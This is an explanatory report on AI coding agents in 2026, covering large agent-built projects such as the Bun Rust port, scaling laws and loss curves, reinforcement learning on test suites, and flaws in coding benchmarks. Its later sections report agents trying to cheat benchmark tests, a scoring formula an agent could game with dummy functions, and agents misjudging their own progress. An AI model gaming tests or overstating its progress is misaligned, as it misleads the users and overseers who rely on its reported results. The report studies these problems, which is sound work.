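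Other problems appeared only in the project as a whole. Parts of Bun depended on each other in circles, which Rust doesn't allow between separately compiled units. An agent translating one file could not fix that, so Sumner had other agents plan a new arrangement and carry it out. This exposed about 16,000 compiler errors, which agents then fixed.

Sumner merged the new version once it passed Bun's entire test suite on every supported platform. On Linux alone, the suite makes over a million checks. The tests were in TypeScript, so they also worked on the Rust version, and he confirmed that the agents had not skipped or deleted any.

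The program has held up fairly well in use. Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust source files from the new Bun in a copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which suggests that this version was already running on a very large number of computers. In tests by the software company Prisma, the Rust version handled all the memory leaks and connection failures that the company had experienced with Bun 1.3.

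The port had bugs and carried some risk. By July, automated testing of Bun's parsers, which interpret code and data files, had led to about 15 fixes, and about 4% of the Rust code was in blocks where the compiler's memory checks don't fully apply. According to Bun, version 1.4.1 fixed 202 issues, but some of them may be much older than the port, so that number is a poor measure of how many bugs the agents introduced.

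### A compiler and a browser

Two earlier projects gave agents less to copy from. In February 2026, Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, reported that 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 had written a C compiler in two weeks for just under $20,000. The compiler had about 100,000 lines of code and could compile the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. Carlini designed the harness and tests but left the agents to write the compiler.

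The agents had no old version to translate, but C has a detailed standard and large test suites, and the agents could check their results against GCC, an established compiler. When they all got stuck on the same bug in the kernel, Carlini used GCC to compile most of the files and the new compiler to compile a random selection, which helped locate the files that the new compiler handled incorrectly. The finished compiler produced slow programs and still needed GCC for one part of starting Linux. Towards the end, new features and fixes often broke things that already worked. After its release, some users found that it failed on a simple "hello world" program because it couldn't find the standard files the program relied on.

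Cursor, which makes a code editor, reported an even larger experiment in January 2026. Hundreds of agents spent about a week building a web browser and wrote more than a million lines of code. Cursor did not publish the cost. People set the goal and designed the system, in which some agents planned the work and others carried it out. The agents could consult the public standards for the web but had no single program to translate. Outside developers soon found that the published code did not compile and that it relied partly on existing libraries to read web pages. Cursor later fixed the build, and the browser could then display simple pages, though with visible flaws.

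The results were worse when the agents had less to check their work against. The Bun port had the complete original code and a thorough test suite, the compiler had tests and a rival compiler for comparison, and the browser project relied mostly on written standards. But the Bun port also used the newest model, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from the checks.

### Why a port is an easier test

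If an agent porting Bun didn't know what a function should do with an empty list, it could read the old function. The agents could also follow the old code's design and its division into files, and use the test suite to tell when the work was finished. In effect, they had a complete record of decisions that Bun's engineers had made over five years. Someone building a new product has to make such decisions themselves, often after talking to users who aren't sure what they want.

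In *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, Gergely says that anyone who wants to repeat the port would need an extremely robust test suite and an engineer who knows the codebase very well. Many old systems have neither. Companies with decades-old COBOL programs might benefit most from cheap ports, but in some cases the people who understood the code have retired and the tests cover only part of what it does.

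Porting is real engineering work, and few teams could have justified spending a year rewriting Bun. The port is good evidence that agents can work on a codebase far larger than their context window if people can divide the work and check it automatically, but much weaker evidence that agents can maintain a product for years. The Rust code still closely follows the structure of the old Zig code, and Sumner plans to reorganise it gradually. If agents could do that for several years without someone like him directing them, it would address the concern about limited memory much better.

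## Does more training still buy more ability?

The agents that ported Bun in May 2026 used a newer model than the ones that wrote the C compiler three months earlier, and newer models are better largely because of their training. Models are first pretrained on text and code, then trained with reinforcement learning. Both stages still seemed to be making models more capable in late 2026, although with a fixed method each improvement takes more training than the last. Training is weakest for work that nobody knows how to check quickly.

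### What scaling laws predict

A model's loss measures how badly it predicts text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model reads the first three words and gives a probability for every possible next token. If it gives "chocolate" a probability of 50%, its loss on that token is −ln(0.5), or about 0.69. At 5%, the loss is about 3.0. The model's overall loss is the average over all the tokens in a sample.

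In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models of different sizes and fitted a formula, known as a scaling law, to their losses:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

N is the number of weights in the model and D is the number of tokens it trains on. The 1.69 is a floor, because no model, however good, could always predict which of several reasonable words a writer would choose. The other two terms shrink as N and D grow.

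DeepMind's Chinchilla model had 70 billion weights and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so the formula gives it a loss of 1.690 + 0.083 + 0.163 = 1.936. Halving the second term takes 7.7 times as many weights, and halving the third takes 11.9 times as much data. Computation grows with the product of weights and data, so halving both terms takes about 91 times as much computation and lowers the loss by 0.12. Another 91-fold increase lowers it by only 0.06. A second reduction of 0.12 would bring the loss down to the floor of 1.690, which no finite amount of computation can reach.

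The formula describes loss, and ability can change much faster or slower. Suppose one token in 1,000 in a program is a hard decision, and training raises the model's chance of getting those tokens right from 10% to 90% without changing anything else. The average loss falls by only about 0.002, but the chance of getting five such decisions right in a row rises from 1 in 100,000 to 59%. A capable model can also have a very high loss. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that a developer could build a very capable model that never outputs the letter Z, and its loss on ordinary text would be infinite.

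### OpenAI's pretraining curve

AI companies usually keep their models' losses secret. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, published those of the company's base models, which have finished pretraining but not had reinforcement learning. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), he wanted developers to agree on limits that they would not cross until they could monitor their models better. The logarithm of perplexity is the loss.

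The test text was code from OpenAI's codebase that the company had kept out of training. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. A later model with a loss of about 0.76 began solving long-standing open problems in mathematics. A loss of 0.91 means the model typically gave the correct next token a 40% chance, and a loss of 0.76 means 47%.

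Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's results. Pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, then seven times as fast, by about 0.156 a year, from February 2026. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses though they were released almost three years apart. So pretraining at OpenAI looked close to a plateau for a while, and then progress resumed.

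The LessWrong forum commenter gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that the acceleration came when OpenAI fixed problems that had kept it from scaling up pretraining for two years, then applied all the research and unused computing power it had accumulated in that time at once. OpenAI mainly credits long-term investment in research and computing, and says automation accounts for only part of the acceleration. Under either account, the slow years would be an engineering problem, and it would remain unclear how long the fast progress can last.

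The curve may also exaggerate the change. The sample of code is small, and Ord worries that the curve's shape is a measurement artefact, though thezvi doubts this. OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which may have distorted the curve. If the new method uses fewer, longer tokens, each one is harder to predict, and the loss can rise even if the model is just as good. But that change came in 2024, so it can't by itself explain a drop that began in 2026. Putting more code in the training data would also lower the loss on code without necessarily improving anything else. Raschka would like to see the losses plotted against computation, because a graph against dates can't show whether OpenAI improved its models more efficiently or just used more computation.

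Anthropic published its own loss curve twelve days after OpenAI, and the curve ended with three unreleased models. According to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), the November model had a much lower loss than earlier ones and was clearly more capable than Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best released model. IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs…* reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ calculations to train, and that he thinks many recent gains came from better algorithms. Hoffmann's formula assumes a fixed training method, so better algorithms can lower the loss without the enormous increases in spending that the formula implies.

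These results weaken one part of the sceptics' case. Marcus credits tools and harnesses for much of the recent progress, but base models have neither when developers measure their loss, and they still got much better at predicting code in 2026. He may still be right about where most of the practical improvement came from, because loss is a poor guide to how well a finished model performs. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, makes this point as Anthropic's chief science officer. He compared losses with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives his figures for four OpenAI models:

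| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss but scored well below o1 and o3, which had much more reinforcement learning. Scores for three versions of Claude Sonnet, from 3.5 to 3.7, similarly rose from 130 to 140 with almost no change in loss. Pachocki accepts this limitation. Mint's *Explained* reports that he also says OpenAI doesn't know the floor for loss on its test data. He expects loss to fall more slowly near the floor while each small reduction brings a larger jump in ability, so a flattening loss curve would not prove that models had stopped improving.

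### How reinforcement learning uses a test suite

Suppose the task is to fix a bug, and the verifier is the project's test suite. The model attempts the fix eight times, each time from a fresh copy of the project. The attempts differ because the software running the model picks tokens partly at random. If two attempts pass the tests, they score 1 and the other six score 0, so the average score is 0.25.

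The training software then subtracts the average from each score, leaving 0.75 for a pass and −0.25 for a failure. It adjusts the weights to make the tokens in the passing attempts more likely and those in the failing attempts less likely, in proportion to these numbers. Then it moves on to another task and repeats the process many thousands of times. This is a simplified version of GRPO, a method the Chinese company DeepSeek made popular.

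The method credits the whole attempt, including any useless detours on the way to a correct fix. The model also learns nothing when every attempt gets the same score. If it has a 2% chance of fixing the bug on each attempt, there is about an 85% chance that all eight attempts will fail and every adjusted score will be zero. Developers can run more attempts, start with easier tasks or give partial credit, but the model usually needs some successes before it can improve.

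Training also needs a large supply of tasks. The shortage that Gu and colleagues described in early 2025 has since eased. *From Repositories to Training Environments* (2026) describes an automated process that turned existing Python projects into 10,159 tasks. In each task, an agent must rebuild a whole project from a written description, and the project's original tests score the result. The process accepts a task only if the original code gets full marks and an empty workspace gets zero.

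The researchers used the scores more simply than in the procedure above. They had a large model attempt each task five times, discarded the low-scoring attempts and fine-tuned a much smaller model on the rest. The small model's score on a separate benchmark of rebuilding projects rose from 23.8% to 46.4% and showed no sign of levelling off as they added tasks. On four other coding benchmarks, it gained between 1.3 and 6.8 percentage points, so the training helped much less with related work than with the same kind of work. Because the small model learned from a stronger one, which scored 55.9% on the main benchmark, the experiment doesn't show that this training can improve the best models.

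### Does reinforcement learning teach anything new?

In April 2025, Yue and colleagues argued that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce. They compared models before and after this training using pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, then

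pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. Yue and colleagues found that the trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and often overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. The pattern held for mathematics, programming and questions about images. Lucky guesses probably don't explain the programming results, because a random program almost never passes a set of tests.

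An invented example shows how this can happen. A base model solves each of two problems 2% of the time. Training raises its success rate to 90% on one problem but cuts it to 0.01% on the other, because the model now rarely uses the approach that works there. With one attempt per problem, the average success rate rises from 2% to 45%. But the average chance of succeeding in at least one of 100 attempts falls from 87% to about 50%.

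Longer training runs gave different results. In May 2025, Nvidia researchers reported training a small model for more than 2,000 steps on a wide range of tasks, including logic puzzles. They tried to stop it from settling on a few familiar approaches too early. The trained model succeeded on some tasks where the starting model failed no matter how many attempts it had. The gains were largest where the starting model was weakest, which suggests that Yue and colleagues' results partly reflected short training on familiar problems.

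Wen and colleagues questioned the measure in June 2025. A base model can reach the right answer to a mathematics problem through faulty reasoning, and often does when given hundreds of attempts. When they counted only attempts with both sound reasoning and the right answer, the trained model stayed ahead at every k. This objection is weaker for code, where the tests check the program and not just a final number.

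Yuan and colleagues later tested more directly for new skills. They invented functions that change strings of letters and taught a model each one separately. Reinforcement learning on problems that combined two functions then helped the model solve problems that combined more of them. Training on single functions did not. So reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills in ways it couldn't before, at least in a simple artificial setting. The experiments on both sides used small models with public weights. Outsiders can't repeat them on the leading commercial models, because companies rarely release the base versions.

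Raising a coding agent's success rate from 2% to 90% matters a great deal to its users even if the model has learned nothing new, because they no longer have to find the one good fix among 50 attempts. But if Yue and colleagues are right, further progress depends on better base models, which makes the fall in pretraining loss in 2026 more important. Larsen and colleagues think more reinforcement learning alone could plausibly turn existing base models into a superhuman AI researcher, though nobody has shown this.

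### An S-shaped curve with a limit

Researchers at Meta and several universities used more than 400,000 hours of graphics-chip time to measure how performance changes as developers spend more on reinforcement learning. Khatri and colleagues published the results in October 2025 as *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. A curve of this form fitted the scores well:

score = R + (A − R) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

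R is the score before training, C is the amount of computation used, and A is the limit the score approaches. M is the amount of computation that achieves half of the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. If R is 20%, A is 60% and B is 1, the score reaches 40% when C equals M, 52% with four times as much computation, and about 58% with 16 times as much. Any further training of the same kind can add only about 2 percentage points.

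The limit depended heavily on how the researchers ran the training. Using more precise numbers in the network's final calculation raised the limit from about 52% to 61%, and a larger model and more room for written reasoning also raised it. Other choices, such as how to average the scores within a group, mostly affected how quickly a model approached its limit.

None of those limits can be a general ceiling for transformers, because other transformers in the same study exceeded them. The limits also depend on the data. Khatri and colleagues tested their models mainly on mathematics problems from the same collection as the training problems, so easier or harder problems would have given different limits. The study compared transformers only with one another, so it can't show whether a higher limit applies to all of them. But it shows that a developer who sees scores level off should try changing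 the recipe before concluding that the architecture is the cause.

### Was the fast progress a one-off?

Ord argues that much of the rapid progress since 2024 came from raising spending on reinforcement learning from a very low starting point. If pretraining costs $100 million and reinforcement learning costs $100,000, a 100-fold increase in reinforcement learning spending adds only about 10% to the total. The next 100-fold increase makes the total about ten times as large.

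In October 2025, Ord estimated that companies had already increased the computation for reinforcement learning about a million-fold while at most doubling the total cost of training. Another million-fold increase would cost roughly a million times as much as a whole training run, which nobody can afford. He also estimated from OpenAI's graphs for its early reasoning models that a gain in accuracy achieved with 100 times as much reasoning per question would instead take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning needs so much computation partly because an attempt at a long task may produce 100,000 tokens but only a single pass or fail, whereas pretraining corrects the model at every token.

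The timing of the speed-up fits his account. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index rose 90% faster after April 2024 than before, roughly when companies turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. Epoch AI also calculates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without that training.

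But the rise since then has been roughly a straight line, with no sign yet of the slowdown that Ord's argument predicts. Part of his case was that pretraining had stalled too, but OpenAI's curve suggests it started improving quickly again about four months after he wrote. Progress at Anthropic may have accelerated. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that capabilities there had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI's help with research probably caused most of the acceleration.

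Another explanation fits Ord's view much better. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that began in 2024, nostalgebraist points out that the 2024 speed-up was specific to OpenAI, and that Anthropic's models sped up by a similar amount in late 2025. Each company's pace therefore doubled once, at different times, and Anthropic's doubling could simply be the same one-off benefit of large-scale reinforcement learning arriving later. If so, Anthropic's pace should stop rising, and it may slow once further increases in reinforcement learning become expensive. If the cause is AI's help with research, the pace should keep increasing as the models improve. A few more model generations should help to show which explanation is right.

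### Work that tests can't score

A test suite can score a bug fix within minutes, but the benefits of choosing a good database structure may not appear until two years later. Lee notes that people may disagree about whether a task was done well even after it is finished. Reinforcement learning needs a score, so training tasks tend to be ones that are easy to score. *From Repositories to Training Environments*, for example, left out projects that need outside services or a graphical interface, and projects with 40,000 or more lines of code.

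One option is to score a design with a formula. To find demanding tasks, the same researchers measured how entangled each project's code was. They counted the pairs of functions in which one can reach the other through a series of calls, including each function paired with itself, and divided by the square of the number of functions. Engineers usually want less entanglement, so a developer might reward agents for lowering this score. A program with 100 functions and 2,000 such pairs scores 0.2. But an agent could cheat by adding 100 functions that do nothing and are never called, which would lower the score to about 0.05 and make the program worse.

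Training a model to imitate human judgement has a similar problem. In 2022, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI used one large model to stand in for human preferences and trained smaller models to predict its ratings. When they optimised a language model against the smaller models, the large model's rating of it rose at first and then fell, while the predicted rating kept rising. Kaplan warns that flawed scoring in reinforcement learning can directly teach agents to maximise their scores instead of doing what people want.

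Softer scores can still be useful. In February 2025, Wei and colleagues at Meta trained a model to fix software issues by scoring how closely the text of each patch matched the one the developers had accepted, without running any tests. The model got better at fixing issues, and also at mathematics and general language tasks. But this kind of score penalises good solutions that look different from the developers', and it can't teach an agent to improve on their design.

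Another approach is to have a second model mark each answer against a checklist written for that question. Gunjal and colleagues found in 2025 that training on medical and scientific questions worked better with these checklists than with a single overall rating. A checklist for software design could ask whether each piece of information is stored in only one place, or whether a new payment method would require changes to unrelated code. The marking would have to be much more accurate than in Cuadron and Gupta's experiment, where models judging finished code were right only 53% of the time.

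Training on checkable tasks might also improve judgement indirectly. In 2025, Huan and colleagues compared more than 20 reasoning models and found that many that had improved at mathematics had gained little elsewhere. In a controlled comparison, reinforcement learning on mathematics carried over to other tasks much better than fine-tuning on worked solutions did. But those tasks were short, and none required a design that would last for years.

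A more direct way to score a design would be to measure how easily it can be extended. An agent could design a program, other agents could try to add the next 20 features from a real project's history, and the score could depend on how many they completed and how much work that took. Comparing eight designs would then mean building 160 features to get eight scores, and those scores wouldn't show which early decisions had helped. The features would also reflect what users asked for after seeing the original program, and users of a different design might have asked for something else.

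## Do coding benchmarks show a plateau?

A coding benchmark is a fixed set of automatically scored programming tasks that developers use to compare models. Top scores on SWE-bench, the best-known benchmark, rose slowly in late 2025 and then climbed to 97%. Broken tasks probably explain part of the slow period. Scores on harder benchmarks are still low, but most of these benchmarks are too new to show a trend. Passing the tests is also a weaker sign of good code than it seems, because project maintainers would reject many of the passing patches.

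### How SWE-bench works

Researchers built SWE-bench in 2023 from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub. Users of these projects report bugs and request features by opening issues, and developers propose code changes by submitting pull requests. Each SWE-bench task pairs an issue with the pull request that resolved it. The agent gets the issue text and a copy of the project from just before the fix, and has to resolve the issue without seeing the developers' solution.

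OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that two groups of hidden tests score the agent's changes. Tests in the first group fail on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed. Tests in the second group pass both before and after a correct fix, so they catch changes that break something else. The agent has to pass every test in both groups.

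One task comes from sympy, a mathematics library. A user had noticed that its function `nthroot_mod` missed a solution when searching for numbers whose fifth power leaves the same remainder as 289 after division by 17. The function left out 0, which is a solution because 289 is 17 × 17. An agent has to find the function, work out why it skips 0 and add the missing case.

When SWE-bench came out in October 2023, the best model, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks, according to Codesota's *SWE-bench*. Many of the tasks were unfair, so in 2024 OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 of them and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. Most later scores are for this cleaner set, so they aren't strictly comparable with Claude 2's 1.96%.

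Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* gives scores for 88 combinations of model and harness. Nearly all used the same minimal harness, which only lets the model run commands. The table shows six models released between August 2025 and July 2026, with separate columns for tasks that would take a person under 15 minutes and one to four hours.

| Model | All 500 tasks | Under 15 minutes (194 tasks) | One to four hours (42 tasks) |
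|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 69.0% | 84% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.4% | 88% | 40% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.2% | 90% | 43% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 82.0% | 90% | 64% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 88.6% | 93% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.0% | 98% | 90% |

The harness was the same throughout, so better harnesses can't explain this rise. That counts against Marcus's view that much of the recent progress came from the software around the models. GPT-5.5 scored higher with the minimal harness (82.6%) than with OpenAI's own Codex (76.4%).

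By September 2026, Vals AI had stopped running the benchmark on new models because it was saturated. Even a perfect score would show ability in only a small part of software engineering. Of the 500 tasks, 455 would each take a person less than an hour, and Willison counted 231 from a single project, the web framework Django.

### Why a score can stall

In the six months before February 2026, the best published score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. To find out whether the small gain was due to the models or the tasks, OpenAI took 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs and had at least six engineers review each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks.

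The most common flaw, found in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was that the tests required details missing from the issue. In a task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the issue is a request for diagrams to show type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds. The hidden tests load a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the issue. An agent that solves the problem but names its function `read_annotation` fails before the tests check anything.

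Another 18.8% of the tasks had tests for features that the task description didn't mention, including the sympy task. The developers' pull request fixed three issues at once, and the tests cover all three, but the agent gets the text of only one. Models often fixed the missing 0 correctly but failed the tests for the other two issues.

Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks, 20 of which are impossible because of flaws like these. Each new model fails half as many of the 80 sound tasks as the one before:

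| Model | Sound tasks failed | All tasks failed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40 | 60 | 40% |
| Second | 20 | 40 | 60% |
| Third | 10 | 30 | 70% |
| Fourth | 5 | 25 | 75% |

The failure rate on the working tasks halved each time. With the broken tasks included, failures fell by a third, then by a quarter, then by a sixth, so someone who didn't know about the broken tasks might conclude that progress was running out. The broken tasks also keep the score from ever passing 80%, however good the models get.

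OpenAI's audit found flaws in 59.4% of 138 tasks, which is 82 tasks, or about 16% of the full set. If no model could pass any of them, the highest possible score would be about 84%. In that case, the best model, at 80.9%, had little room to improve, and the slow progress was poor evidence that models had stalled. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* previously put the error rate at only 5–10%, but now rates the benchmark as flawed.

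Models have since scored well above 84%. Opus 5 scored 97%, which means it solved 485 tasks, including at least 67 of the 82 that OpenAI considered flawed. A strong model can sometimes guess what a hidden test requires, for example by following the naming habits in the surrounding code. Another possible explanation is that models had seen the answers. OpenAI found that every leading model it tested could reproduce the developers' fix, or exact details of the problem, for some tasks. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI thought were almost impossible. On one of them, the hidden tests required a specific new parameter that the issue did not clearly ask for, and the model recalled in its chain of thought roughly which version of Django had introduced it.

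SWE-bench Verified probably understated progress in late 2025 and may have overstated it in 2026. The gain on longer tasks, from 26% to 90%, is too large to dismiss, but nobody can say how much of it came from memorization. OpenAI stopped reporting its scores on the benchmark and recommended a newer one, SWE-bench Pro.

### The replacement had the same problem

SWE-bench Pro uses longer tasks in several programming languages. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026, notes that the best score on the benchmark's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. It also estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

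OpenAI's reviewers first used an automatic filter to pick out 286 suspicious tasks in SWE-bench Pro. Agents then inspected each project and ran its tests, and a researcher made the final decision, marking 200 tasks as broken. In a separate review, five engineers checked each task and marked 249 as broken. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

If all of the broken tasks had been impossible, no model could have scored much above 70%, but some were too easy. The engineers thought the tests for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks checked too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete solution could pass. Such flaws raise scores, while the strict tests in the pylint example lower them, and readers can't tell from the total score which effect is larger.

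The harness matters here too. According to Wombatech's *SWE-bench Pro*, the 80.3% was Claude Fable 5's score with Anthropic's own harness. In June 2026, the best score on the standard leaderboard, run by Scale AI, was 59.1%, by the older GPT-5.4. These are different models, so the harness may account for only part of the gap. But a trend line from an early score on a standard harness to a later one on a company's own harness will overstate how fast the models improved.

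Benchmark scores can also understate a model's ability. In February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded its harness and test environments for SWE-bench Verified and raised the limit on how much text models could use. Scores improved significantly, so some of the earlier failures had come from the way Epoch AI ran the models.

### Bigger jobs and vaguer instructions

Bug fixes in SWE-bench Verified typically change a few dozen lines. Newer benchmarks require thousands of lines, and in some of them the agent must work out much of the design.

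Mercor's *DeepSWE* has 113 tasks across 91 projects. According to the paper, none of the solutions come from existing public code, so models shouldn't have been able to memorise them. *RoadmapBench* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) has 115 tasks, each of which requires an agent to upgrade a real program from one version to the next. The median task has five parts, and the instructions specify how the new functions should behave.

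The tasks in *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) are larger still. One is to rewrite Kubernetes, which manages programs across many computers, in a different programming language. Another is to build a working copy of the chat service Slack. Each of the 20 tasks would take an expert 40 to 400 hours, while agents get two to ten.

*LoLBench* (Peng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on the proposals that developers write before making major changes to large open-source projects. Each proposal explains what users need and outlines a design in about 5,000 words. The agent has to decide which parts of the system to change, in codebases that average 2.4 million lines. One example in the paper is a proposal to replace Python's parser, the part that works out the structure of a program.

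| Benchmark | Best score | Model | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | 70% | Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 |
| RoadmapBench | 39.1% | Claude Opus 4.7 | May 2026 |
| SWE-Marathon | under 30% | best of 13 combinations of model and harness | mid-2026 |
| LoLBench | 14% | Claude Opus 5 | September 2026 |

The DeepSWE score comes from a leaderboard that theanonymousone (2026) shared on a programmers' forum in *DeepSWE Benchmark updated with GLM 5.2 and updated results for other models*. By September, the highest score on Mercor's leaderboard was 71.4%. This is close to the June score, but that score had a margin of error of four points either way, so we can't tell from the two scores whether anything changed. Fable 5 cost about $22 per task, three times as much as GPT-5.5, which scored 67%.

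Opus 4.7's scores fall quickly as tasks get bigger. It solved 82% of SWE-bench Verified, where the developers' solutions average about 33 lines. *ChainSWE* (Jin, Tung and colleagues, 2026) lists its score on SWE-bench Pro, where solutions average about 107 lines, as 64.3%. On RoadmapBench, where the median solution is 3,700 lines, it scored 39.1%. These benchmarks also differ in their harnesses, programming languages and how likely models are to have seen the solutions.

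Agents often finished much of the work on tasks they failed, as they did on Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench. On RoadmapBench, Opus 4.7 scored 69% when Xu and colleagues gave partial credit. On LoLBench, Opus 5 running in Claude Code passed 53% of the tests for new behaviour but completed only 14% of the tasks. A partly finished upgrade could still save a company a lot of time if an engineer can tell which parts are finished.

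Agents often misjudge their own progress. Desai and colleagues found that many failures occurred because agents checked their work poorly, decided the task was impossible or stopped too early. The LoLBench results look similar. Opus 5 in Claude Code used less than one of its six hours per task on average, so it seldom ran out of time.

Peng and colleagues think a major problem is finding all the code that needs to change. When they gave three agents a list of the files in the developers' solution and a description of the functions to write, success rates rose by 16 to 22 percentage points. The best agent still completed only 34% of the tasks. Some of the gain may have come from the descriptions revealing names that the hidden tests use. The tests should depend on such names less often than those in SWE-bench, because they check only behaviour that a user of the system can see, but an audit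 like OpenAI's would be the best way to find out.

### Low scores on new benchmarks

A low score on a new benchmark is weak evidence of a ceiling, because people who build benchmarks usually choose tasks that current models fail. Desai and colleagues tested candidate tasks on leading agents and chose the final set partly for difficulty. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), in *GDPx*, describe how hard it is to write fair tasks that today's best models solve less than 20% of the time. Their benchmark covers 11 fields, including software engineering, law and chip design. When they published it in November 2026, the best model scored 12% overall, but that score is a poor guide to performance in software engineering because nearly every model scored zero in finance and law.

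A better test is whether scores stay low as new models come out. Scores started at 2% on SWE-bench and 23% on SWE-bench Pro, and both soon rose. On RoadmapBench, Opus 4.7 solved 39.1% of the tasks, up from 32.2% for Opus 4.6. The RoadmapBench and SWE-Marathon scores in the table all predate Opus 5, which did much better than Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Verified.

LoLBench is the best evidence here for the sceptics, because it did test Opus 5. The model solved 97% of small bug fixes but completed 14% of large proposals. That is a big gap in ability in September 2026, though one round of results can't show whether it is closing. Benchmark builders also keep making longer tests. Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)* describes one from September 2026 that has 34 tasks, such as rewriting Git in another language, and gives agents up to 20 hours for each.

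### How often agents cheat

Agents sometimes try to pass a test without doing the work. Desai and colleagues used a language model to help review all 1,300 runs on SWE-Marathon and found attempts to cheat, successful or not, in 13.8% of them. They had designed the benchmark to resist cheating by giving each task several independent checks and searching it for weaknesses before accepting it.

Other benchmarks may be easier to cheat. Desai and colleagues cite a study of five major benchmarks for command-line agents, which found that more than 15% of the tasks had tests an agent could trick. If nobody reviews the runs, scores could rise partly because agents have got better at cheating. The problem is likely to matter more on long tasks, which give an agent more time to look for a shortcut and more reason to take one.

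### Would the maintainers accept the code?

SWE-bench's tests check whether a patch works, but maintainers also care whether it is readable, follows the project's conventions and leaves unrelated code alone. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) asked four maintainers from three of the SWE-bench projects to review 296 patches by agents, as if deciding whether to merge them. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an agent had written each patch.

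The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had merged years earlier, and accepted only 68% of them. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by this figure, so a model would score 50% if maintainers accepted 34% of its patches. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have turned down roughly half of the agents' patches that passed the tests.

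Some patches were rejected for poor style, but others broke other code or did not solve the problem even though they had passed. The study may be too harsh on agents because they had only one attempt, while a human developer whose patch is rejected can usually fix it and try again. METR thinks that better instructions could solve many of the problems, and says explicitly that its results don't show a fundamental limit on what agents can do.

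In METR's data, the maintainers' acceptance rate seemed to be rising about 10 percentage points a year more slowly than the benchmark score. METR called this weak evidence, because the difference was no longer statistically significant when it included only models that were the best available at their release. A LessWrong post, *Are LLMs not getting better*, concluded from METR's data that language models had not become better at programming for over a year. It compared three ways of predicting the acceptance rate and found that a flat line did best, followed by a line with one step in late 2024, and then a sloping line.

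Five models are far too few to support that conclusion. With so little data, a flat line can easily predict best even if the true rate is rising, because the slope can't be estimated well. The models were also an odd mix. As one commenter pointed out, three of the five came from Anthropic's mid-priced Sonnet line, and the newest was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025. The author admits that newer models may have improved and that nobody had measured their acceptance rates as carefully.

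In METR's breakdown of the rejections, Sonnet 4.5 improved on the older Claude Opus 4 mainly in code quality. GPT-5, released between the two, did much worse on code quality than Anthropic's models. Code quality therefore seems to depend on how a company trains its models, which makes an architectural explanation less likely.

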